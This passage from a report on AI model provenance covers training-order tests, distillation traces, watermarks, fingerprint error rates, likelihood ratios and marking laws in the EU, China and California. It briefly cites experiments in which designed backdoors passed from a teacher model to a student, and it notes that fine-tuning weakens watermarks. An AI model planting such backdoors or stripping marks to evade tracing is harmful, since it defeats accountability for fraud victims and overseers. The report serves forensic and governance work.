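log(p(xᵢ) / p₀(xᵢ))

where p is the probability that the suspect gives the passage and p₀ is the probability from an independent reference model, which allows for some passages being easy for any model to predict. It then measures the rank correlation between these values and the passages' positions in B's training. Because the order was random, the test gives a true p-value for the hypothesis that the suspect is independent of B's training.

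The correlations were small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. Similarly, faint traces of a model's random initialization show up only across a great many weights.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers published the training data in order. They used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for Pythia and 1 to 5 million for OLMo. The p-value was at most one in 100 million in all but six cases, and in three of those six the fine-tuning had badly damaged the model. The test also distinguished the two similar Pythia models. One of them had a p-value of about 10⁻²³ with its own training order and 0.15 with the other's.

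The test also found a labelling error. A Pythia model that many researchers use to study training had no detectable link to the documented order of its data, but it matched the order of a different version of the data with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

The test still works if the service returns only text, but less efficiently. The investigator can send the beginning of a passage and record whether the reply continues it correctly. One attempt at each of 3 million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that checking 64 million tokens would cost $179 at the May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. That price is low, but their calculation implies 56 million separate requests, which a host could notice or block.

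### The same test with text alone

An investigator who has only text can look for phrases copied from the training data and check whether they come more often from data used late in training. This takes far more text than the responder has. Kuditipudi and colleagues put the requirement at several hundred thousand tokens, but their results suggest more. With text from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 at 640,000 tokens and 0.025 at 1.28 million, which is about 5,000 messages as long as the responder's. After another 10% of training, the median was still 0.044 with 19 million tokens. The researchers suggest using this method to estimate how much of the text on a social network comes from a particular model.

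A more sensitive method requires the developer to repeat the end of B's training several times with the same data in a different order. Text from B should be more likely under the real B than under these alternative versions. On toy models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. With OLMo 2 7B, the median p-value for 640 tokens was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or higher.

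Those p-values are approximate because the OLMo experiment had only two alternative versions and assumed that the scores follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, the lowest possible p-value from two alternatives is one in three. Fine-tuning the toy model on as little as 1% of the original amount of data also made the method fail, even with 32,000 tokens. The method might therefore link a long text to B, but would probably miss F.

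Both methods work only if the developer has kept the training data in the order it was used and is willing to use it for the test. Many developers don't want to reveal their data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest publishing the order of a harmless part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check the result.

A low p-value also wouldn't prove that the suspect has B's weights. It would only rule out that the suspect was trained independently of B, and S wasn't, because it learned from text that B wrote. The experiments covered only fine-tunes and averages of fine-tunes, so they don't show whether a student would pick up enough of the pattern for the test to detect it.

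### What distillation leaves behind

S and B share no weights, so comparing weights can't link them. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes weight fingerprints as typically weak under distillation. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that the toolkit made a few mistakes, one involving distillation, and that Cisco considers them a fundamental limit of comparing two models' weights.

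Some reported successes with distilled models trace the student to the model whose weights it started from, not to its teacher. Zhang and colleagues report that their attention-based method, AttnDiff, can survive distillation, but they compared each student with its starting model. Wu and colleagues likewise looked for the Qwen or Llama model underneath each R1 distillation, not for R1, the teacher. These tests would help with a student that began as a copy of a known model, but they couldn't connect S to B.

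A student doesn't necessarily inherit its teacher's faults. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then gave both models pairs of questions, one about a subject that is politically sensitive in China and one about a similar event elsewhere. One pair covered the Great Leap Forward famine and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four other models scored the answers for censorship from 0 to 100. The teacher scored 45 points higher on the Chinese questions than on the matching ones, while the student scored 1.4 points lower. Before the training, gpt-oss-120b had also shown almost no difference.

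Yu and colleagues work for CTGT, a company that sells such models, so they have an interest in this result. It is still plausible, because the student learned from financial problems, which gave it few chances to copy political evasions. But it doesn't show that distillation is safe in general. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which specially designed backdoors passed from teacher to student. If S learned from B's persuasive messages, the responder should expect S to share B's faults in persuasion more than B's faults in, say, medical advice.

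A suspected student may therefore have learned from a teacher even if it lacks the teacher's best-known quirk. Improved skill isn't evidence of a teacher either. Yu and colleagues also trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b on its own corrected answers, and it did as well on the financial test as the one that had learned from DeepSeek.

### Can a watermark or a detector identify the teacher?

A student model can learn its teacher's watermark, as happened in Scharff and colleagues' tests with Llama. But that student began as a copy of the teacher and learned from watermarked output throughout. S began from random weights, and if it also splits text into different tokens from B, it would probably learn a less distinct version of the watermark.

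Mixing in other training text would weaken the mark further. Suppose 40% of the tokens in B's text are green, compared with 25% in ordinary text, and S, trained on an equal mixture of the two, ends up halfway between them at 32.5%. A 200-token message from S would have about 65 green tokens, for a z of about 2.4, barely above the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. With 1,000 tokens, z would be about 5.5. But a positive result wouldn't prove that anyone had distilled B on purpose, because S might have learned from web pages that contained B's marked text.

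Without a watermark, the investigator can check whether a suspected student has become more like the teacher. Wu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1. They compared its most common first token on each prompt with the answers of 13 smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 69% of prompts before distillation from R1 and 79% after, so distillation had apparently made it more like its teacher.

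Agreement with the teacher would not have identified the students, though. Two Qwen3 models agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 86% of prompts and InternLM agreed with it on 85%, at least as often as any of the R1 distillations did. As a group, the distillations did not differ significantly from the other models (p = 0.13). Shared data could again explain the high agreement, since the closest models mostly came from Chinese laboratories. The comparison with Llama was informative only because Wu and colleagues knew how the student behaved before distillation, and S has no earlier model to compare.

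Style classifiers such as Ko and colleagues' ATLAS have done better at recognising a teacher in a student's text, but they can also point to a teacher for models that nobody has shown to be students. If the responder's tests point to B as the teacher, she has a reason to look for records of many requests to B or a training set containing B's answers. Either would be much stronger evidence than the similarity.

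### Checking weights against behaviour

NVIDIA's Nemotron models have documented parents, so they can be used to compare the two kinds of evidence. NVIDIA built some of them on Alibaba's Qwen weights, some on Meta's Llama weights and some on its own. Chang and colleagues, at Cisco and the company VAIL, asked whether the Qwen-based models still look like Qwen after NVIDIA trained them further and renamed them.

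Cisco's kit compared the weights of 184 models and listed the 15 nearest to each Nemotron model. VAIL's method compared how 1,159 models responded to fixed inputs and listed the 100 nearest. It uses the scores a model gives to every possible next token, so it needs more access than an ordinary chat service provides. The table shows the share of these neighbours that were Qwen models.

| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share by weights | Qwen share by behaviour |
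|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of all models compared | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order the documents imply. When Chang and colleagues shuffled the group labels 100,000 times, an order this clear almost never appeared. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, did not show the same consistent excess of Qwen neighbours.

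The models built on NVIDIA's own weights were no closer to Qwen than the average model was when compared by weights, but they had more Qwen neighbours than expected when compared by behaviour. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, and learning from Qwen's text would produce this pattern. However, the behavioural comparison included only ten such models, and Chang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

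These are averages over groups and would be weak evidence about any one model. A Qwen-based Nemotron model had about three Qwen models among its 15 nearest by weights, compared with about two expected by chance. The measure also counts any Qwen model as a match, so it doesn't show how often the actual parent came first. Cisco describes the similarity as a reason to investigate further, and requires evidence that one model's weights derive from another's before formally claiming lineage.

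That rule doesn't clearly classify S. Chang and colleagues count "formal" distillation as lineage, but not training on another model's text by itself, and S's maker trained it on B's answers to imitate B. A responder looking for inherited faults has to test S in either case. If she later obtains the service's files and finds that the model behaves like B but has unrelated weights, she should consider both that it is a student of B and that it was trained on the same data as B.

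## How reliable must attribution be for governance to rest on it?

The responder has several ways to link a text to a model, or a model to its relatives, and all of them are sometimes wrong. How much the errors matter depends on how many models she has to choose from and what she plans to do with the answer. A test can be accurate enough for choosing which models to examine next but far too unreliable to justify removing one from a hosting site.

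### How many innocent models a good test flags

Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 1%. The responder runs it on 30,000 candidates, one of which wrote the fraudulent message. The test will probably flag the right model, but it will also flag about 300 others. The chance that any particular flagged model is the source is therefore only

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.01 × 29,999) = 0.0033, or 0.33%

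If server records had already narrowed the list to five models, including the source, the test would flag the source 98% of the time and wrongly flag an average of 0.04 models among the other four. A flagged model would then be the source about 96% of the time. The test is the same in both cases, but here the records have already ruled out nearly all the models it could have wrongly flagged.

The 96% figure assumes that the source is one of the five. If the chance of that is only 50%, a flagged model is the source about 92% of the time. The figure also assumes that the other four are no more likely to be flagged than an unrelated model, but models on a shortlist often resemble one another. If the other four were fine-tunes of B that the test flagged 30% of the time, a flagged model would be the source only 45% of the time. The responder therefore needs to know the test's error rate on models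 like those on her list.

### What a perfect score on a benchmark proves

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, made no false matches on 107 unrelated pairs of models. That doesn't mean its false positive rate is zero. If the true rate were p, the chance of no false matches in 107 independent tests would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁷

This is 5% when p is about 2.8%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the result can't rule out a false-match rate that high. At that rate, comparing one suspect with 2.9 million repositories would produce about 80,000 false matches. The true rate could be much lower, but the benchmark is too small to show it.

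A quick way to estimate this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of error-free tests.

| Unrelated pairs tested without a false match | Highest plausible false positive rate | False matches across 2.9 million repositories at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 107 (modelDNA) | 2.8% | 80,000 |
| 672 (TrFP) | 0.45% | 13,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,900 |
| 8.7 million | 0.00003% | 1 |

These limits are too optimistic, because the pairs in a benchmark aren't independent. Pairing 78 models with one another gives 3,003 pairs, but each model appears in 77 of them, so one unusual model could affect many results. The limits also apply only to the kind of pair in the benchmark. A tool that never confuses Llama with Qwen might still confuse two fine-tunes of Llama.

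Some methods don't need millions of trials to establish their false positive rate. Zhu and colleagues' independence test, for example, calculates it from the arbitrary order of a model's hidden units. If the test gives a p-value of one in a trillion, a search of 2.9 million repositories is very unlikely to produce a match that strong by chance. However, every ordinary fine-tune of B could also match that strongly, so the responder would still have a long list of candidates.

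### How forensic scientists report a match

Courts have faced this problem with older kinds of evidence. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed comparisons of fingerprints, bite marks, marks on bullets and similar evidence. It argued that an examiner's experience can't show that a method is reliable, and that researchers have to measure the error rate by testing examiners on samples whose source only the researchers know. The council reported that the false positive rate for fingerprints from crime scenes could be as high as one in 306 according to one study and one in 18 according to another. These are upper limits, like the 2.8% for modelDNA.

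Many forensic scientists express the strength of a match as a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the result if the suspect is the source, divided by the probability of the same result if it isn't. For the test above, the ratio is 98%/1%, or 98. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. With five equally likely suspects, the odds that any one of them is the source start at 1 to 4 and rise to 24.5 to 1 if the test flags it. With 30,000 suspects, they start at 1 to 29,999 and rise only to about 1 to 300.

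A likelihood ratio lets the examiner describe the test without judging the rest of the case. It also helps prevent the common mistake of concluding from a 1% false positive rate that a match is 99% certain.

The examiner has to say which other possible source the marked model was compared with. With Scharff and colleagues' watermark, a positive result was about 99 times as likely for text from the marked model as for text from an unrelated one, but only 2.8 times as likely as for text from its German fine-tune. A court given only the first ratio could think the test had ruled out the fine-tune.

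Independent evidence can make up for a long list of candidates. Three independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 98, would have a combined ratio of about 941,000, enough to identify one model among 30,000 with 97% confidence. But three classifiers applied to the same message would probably make some of the same mistakes, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence. A classifier's result and a server log entry are much closer to being independent.

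### What each decision requires

The responder can estimate how sure she needs to be by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. If C is the cost of acting against the wrong model and L is the loss from leaving the right one alone, she should act when the probability that she has the right model is above

C / (C + L)

Suppose it costs $100 to test a model for the fraudulent behaviour, and missing the source would cost future victims $50,000. Testing a model is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.2% chance of being the source. Each of the 300 or so models flagged in the large search has a 0.33% chance, so it is worth testing them all, at a cost of about $30,000. Testing all 30,000 candidates would cost $3 million, far more than the $50,000 it could save. So although the first test is nearly useless as grounds for an accusation, it can eliminate 99% of the follow-up testing.

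Removing a model requires more certainty. If taking down the wrong model did as much harm as leaving the true source online, the threshold would be 50%. If a regulator considered punishing an innocent developer ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the threshold would be 10/11, or about 91%. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and generally avoid expressing that standard as a number.

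| Decision | What the responder has to identify | Harm if she is wrong | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn a model's users | Family or base model | Needless alarm | A match from a short list of candidates |
| Test a model's relatives | Family or base model | Wasted testing | A screening test that rarely misses the source |
| Remove a model from a hosting site | Checkpoint | Innocent users lose a useful model | Matching files, or a comparison of weights with other evidence |
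| Penalise a company | Checkpoint, and what the company did wrong | An unjust penalty | A test with known error rates, repeated by someone neutral, plus company records |
| Convict a person | Who ran the model | A wrongful conviction | Logs, payments or a seized computer, with model tests as support |

Even a warning can do harm, because if the responder warned the users of all 300 models, most of them would receive a false alarm and might ignore the next warning.

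A hosting site can sometimes remove a model without knowing whether it caused the incident. If the site forbids models made for fraud and F readily writes fraudulent messages when tested, the site can remove F on that evidence, even if F didn't write the message that started the investigation. The responder still needs to identify the right file, but she doesn't need to prove where the message came from.

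Milder measures need less evidence. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which draws on a 2024 workshop, suggests that hosting sites could issue warnings, require changes to a project or make it harder to find in searches before removing it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists similar options for companies that run models as a service, which can block certain users, limit how often they use the model, turn off features, forbid some uses or shut the model down.

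O'Brien and colleagues designed their framework for models whose developer controls access, and they consider these restrictions largely unenforceable for open models. But a company that hosts F could apply all of them to its own service.

They also recommend preparing alternatives for customers before an interruption. In their hypothetical example, a company limits most customers' use of a model but exempts emergency services and similar users. Preparations like this reduce the harm of acting against the wrong model, so a company can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

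### What the marking laws ask for

Cebrian and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act's rules on transparency and incident reporting implicitly assume that somebody can identify the model behind an output. They have a fair point about incident reports, which are of limited use if nobody knows which model they concern. But for marking, Article 50(2) only requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect that AI made or altered it. The mark doesn't have to name the model.

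China and California have their own rules for marking AI content, which require the hidden mark to contain more information.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | China's labelling measures | California AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Who has to mark content | Providers of generative AI systems | Companies offering generative AI services to the public in China | Makers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users |
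| What the hidden mark has to show | That AI made or altered the content | That AI made it, the provider's name or code, and a reference number | The provider, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier |
| Does the law cover text? | Yes | Yes | No |

California comes closest to requiring attribution to a model, but its law wouldn't help with the text of the fraudulent message. All three laws also depend on the system identifying itself truthfully, so they help mainly with providers who obey them, and a fraudster who runs F on his own laptop has no reason to add a mark.

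The EU has published the most detail about how its duty should work. According to the European Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code is voluntary and adds no obligations to the Act. Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in July 2026. The Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of that month.

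The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) generally calls for two marks, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. The code requires one on text longer than 200 tokens but allows that it may be less reliable than on very long text. The responder's message has 250 tokens, so a service that follows the code should have watermarked it.

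The provider also has to offer a detector. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage the provider to record the system and company names in the metadata, and say that it may add the model's identifier and version. Even if the mark doesn't name anyone, the responder can use a positive result to work out whom to ask for logs, because each detector checks for content from one provider's system. Providers may restrict unreliable text detectors to verified experts. They have to give law enforcement and regulators free access with no limit on requests.

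By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their watermark detectors work together. They can do this with a shared detector, a common way of sending queries to the right detector, or a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use. Any of these would spare the responder from trying each provider's detector separately.

The marking duty doesn't cover some of the content that matters in investigations. The European Commission's guidelines exclude source code, translations and short outputs, as Reed Smith explains, so a compliant service wouldn't have to mark attack code. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the guidelines aren't binding. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, but they apply only after formal adoption in all languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

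### How the laws treat open weights

The EU's marking duty mainly covers AI systems rather than the models inside them. Addleshaw Goddard notes that Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models. Open-source systems must comply, but according to Reed Smith, a model that isn't a complete system falls outside the article. B's developer could therefore publish unmarked weights, while a company that used F to run a public chat service in the EU would have to mark F's output.

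The first draft of the code suggested putting marks in the weights of open models, which Cooley says was meant to help companies using those models comply. The final code only encourages developers to do this, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) says the requirement was softened. The softer wording seems reasonable because fine-tuning and merging easily weaken such marks, but it leaves most of the work to people who build on open models.

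Those people may rely on the original developer's marking and test results if the marking still meets the code's requirements, but they remain responsible for the outcome. A test of B would provide little evidence about F, because F's maker may have weakened the mark by fine-tuning.

The code makes some allowances for open models. Under the code, providers should normally forbid the removal of metadata, but for an open-source model a note in the documentation is enough. The rules on protecting signing keys are also looser when the system runs on a user's own machine.

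California's law uses licence terms to address people who modify a model. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee disabled it. This rule is hard to apply to an open model, because the developer usually doesn't know who has downloaded it. From January 2027, the law also forbids model-hosting sites from knowingly offering generative systems that lack the required marks. For image generators, this could have more effect than the licensing rule, because there are far fewer large hosting sites than users.

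China's measures apply to companies that provide a service, so they don't cover someone running a model privately. However, they forbid anyone from maliciously removing or forging labels.

### What developers disclose

Developers of open models have published very little about how others could trace their models. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical documents for 16 models and found no mention of provenance or forensic measures taken for safety. Ten of the models, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, were chosen as the most popular from each of ten organisations. These organisations had the most downloads on Hugging Face, as of October 2025, among those that had released a foundation model that year. The other six models were image and video generators that people use for deepfakes.

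Casper and colleagues warn, however, that a developer may have used such a measure without mentioning it. A secret fingerprint can work better if few people know about it, but an investigator can't ask for the key to a fingerprint she doesn't know exists. Developers could disclose that a model has a fingerprint, who can test for it and how often the test is wrong, without revealing the secret questions.

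The same documents give more detail on some other safeguards. Those for six of the ten most-downloaded models mentioned selecting training data for safety, and OpenAI had published a separate paper on how gpt-oss behaved after harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues suggest that the documents may omit tracing because developers rarely use the techniques, don't report using them, or don't yet have methods that work well. The survey covers models released up to October 2025, so it excludes later ones such as Kimi K3.

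### What counts as a derivative

Error rates also depend on which models count as related. Suppose a tool flags 60 of 100 pairs in which the two models come from the same family but differ in size. Those 60 flags are true matches if the definition of "related" includes such pairs, and false positives if it doesn't.

Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution proposes a standard definition under which two models are linked if one model's weights derive from the other's through further training, distillation, a mechanical change such as quantization or merging, or exact copying. Any combination of these steps counts, however long the chain.

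F, M and Q would therefore be linked to B. S would be too if its training counts as distillation, though this stretches the idea of weight derivation.

Cisco lists eight kinds of similarity that don't make two models related, including having the same design, tokenizer or training goal, and even starting from the same random seed. Under this definition, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 are unrelated because Meta trained them separately. Cisco argues that a broader definition could extend licence claims to every model with the same design and overwhelm audits with false positives.

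This is a sensible rule for licences, but it could mislead someone investigating a fault. The two Llama models could have learned the same dangerous behaviour from similar training data, so models that are "independent" in Cisco's sense may still share faults.

The definition also sets no minimum share, so a merge with 1% of B's weights is as much a derivative as a light fine-tune. A law that attached duties to every derivative would need another rule for when B's contribution is too small to matter.

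As evidence that one model derives from another, Cisco accepts official documents that name the parent and the method, direct inspection of the checkpoints, or outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. Wide citation alone is weak evidence. The analysis used to accuse Huawei of copying Qwen drew wide attention although no neutral party had replicated it.

If the evidence is unclear, Cisco treats the models as independent, reasoning that a false accusation causes immediate harm, while other checks can catch a missed relationship. That is a good default for a licence dispute. For the responder, though, an unnecessary test of a possible relative costs $100, while a missed relative might go on defrauding people. She should test models even when the evidence is too unclear for Cisco to call them related, but without accusing their makers.

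### Reference fingerprints and parent records

One proposal is for developers to deposit reference material with a trusted body when they release a model. The simplest item is a cryptographic hash of the model's files, a short code that changes if even one byte of them does. It would identify exact copies of B with almost no risk of a false match, but it wouldn't match F, M or Q. The developer could also deposit B's secret questions and answers in a sealed, dated record, which would make it much harder to falsely claim a rival's model.

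Partnership on AI recommends that original developers release their models with fingerprints, but it doesn't ask this of people who adapt the models. It also warns that determined users may remove fingerprints and that tracing can conflict with privacy. Storing watermark keys centrally would create another risk, because someone who stole them could forge the marks of many models at once.

Planting a fingerprint can take minutes, but measuring its error rate takes much longer, and a hobbyist who publishes a small LoRA may lack both the skill and the money to do it. A hash takes almost no effort to compute and is probably the most that a registry could reasonably require from everyone.

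Hosting sites could also check the parents that uploaders declare. The site would compare each model only with its declared parent, which takes far fewer comparisons than searching the whole site. Casper and colleagues say that a complete system would have to handle thousands of new models a day. At modelDNA's two minutes per scan, 3,000 uploads would take 100 hours of computing, which five ordinary computers could do in a day.

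The main danger would then be rejecting honest declarations. If 3,000 honest uploaders a day were checked and the check failed for 5% of them, 150 people a day would have to explain themselves. A "verified" label would do less harm than a ban on unverified models. Partnership on AI raises similar objections to reviewing models before upload, because developers often release many versions in quick succession and the review could make a hosting site resemble a publisher. An uploader who wanted to hide a parent model could still leave the field blank or share the model elsewhere.

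In principle, a developer could prove a model's history cryptographically. Casper and colleagues describe proof-of-training methods for showing that a model went through a particular process without revealing private data. But these methods currently require far too much computation for large models, and Casper and colleagues expect them to be useful only in niche cases.

### Logs and privacy

People have used hosting companies' logs to identify models in real incidents, and storing the logs needn't cost much. A service that handles a million requests a day, at 2,000 tokens per exchange, would produce roughly 8 GB of plain text a day. But those logs would also contain people's medical questions, business plans and private messages, which a thief or a prying employee could read.

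Logging is optional under the EU code, whereas the first draft required it "where necessary", as Freshfields points out. If a provider keeps logs for this purpose, the code limits them to the system's outputs and gives users control over what the provider keeps and for how long. The code also states that it creates no general commitment to log prompts.

Logging only outputs protects privacy, but it would prevent some kinds of tracing. In Chocron and colleagues' method for finding an agent's owner, the planted code reaches the model as part of a prompt, so a company that logged only outputs might have no record of it. Keeping both prompts and outputs for a short period, with access only for a specific incident, would preserve more evidence than an output log and expose less than a permanent archive. It would work only if investigators asked before the company deleted the records.

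China's labelling measures are narrower. A provider can supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it, but must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

A company that rents out computers can keep billing and usage records, but it usually doesn't see what its customers' models write. Inspecting the text as well would be much more intrusive and would still miss anyone running a model at home.

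### Better tests and neutral laboratories

The EU code asks providers to show low error rates on varied samples, including content from other sources, but sets no maximum rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers can use their own. The code also says that forensic methods, which look for AI content after somebody has removed the marks, aren't mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. Providers may offer them as an extra and restrict the results to experts.

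A useful public benchmark would include models that were not used to develop any of the tools being tested, and would report separate error rates for unrelated models, siblings and students. It would also include models that had been modified several times, as real derivatives often are. Casper and colleagues point out that no standard benchmark tests watermarks after sequences such as quantization followed by fine-tuning. Some test models should come from people who know the attribution method and are trying to defeat it.

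The organisers would have to keep part of the collection private so that developers can't tune their tools to it. They would also need to add new models regularly, since a tool tested on last year's fine-tunes may fail on this year's. A shared collection would be expensive, but less so than having every small developer build its own.

A neutral laboratory could run these tests, repeat disputed comparisons, and examine secret keys and private weights without publishing them. The EU code already requires signatories to give the authorities access to their marking and detection tools on a reasoned request, with protection for trade secrets. It also requires a detector to give users, on request, a signed record of a result with a hash of the content and the time of the test. A court could use this record to check that nobody had changed the file or the result afterwards. The provider has to delete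 the submitted content, so the investigator should keep the original.

The laboratory would need legal protection too. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open models don't reliably protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

Independent testing would matter most to small developers accused by mistake. Huawei had a research laboratory that could answer critics who accused it of copying Qwen. A student who had published F might not have the money to repeat the test, or the early checkpoints that could show how F was made. If a regulator penalised her based on an attribution test, it would be fair for the regulator to pay for a second test by a different laboratory.
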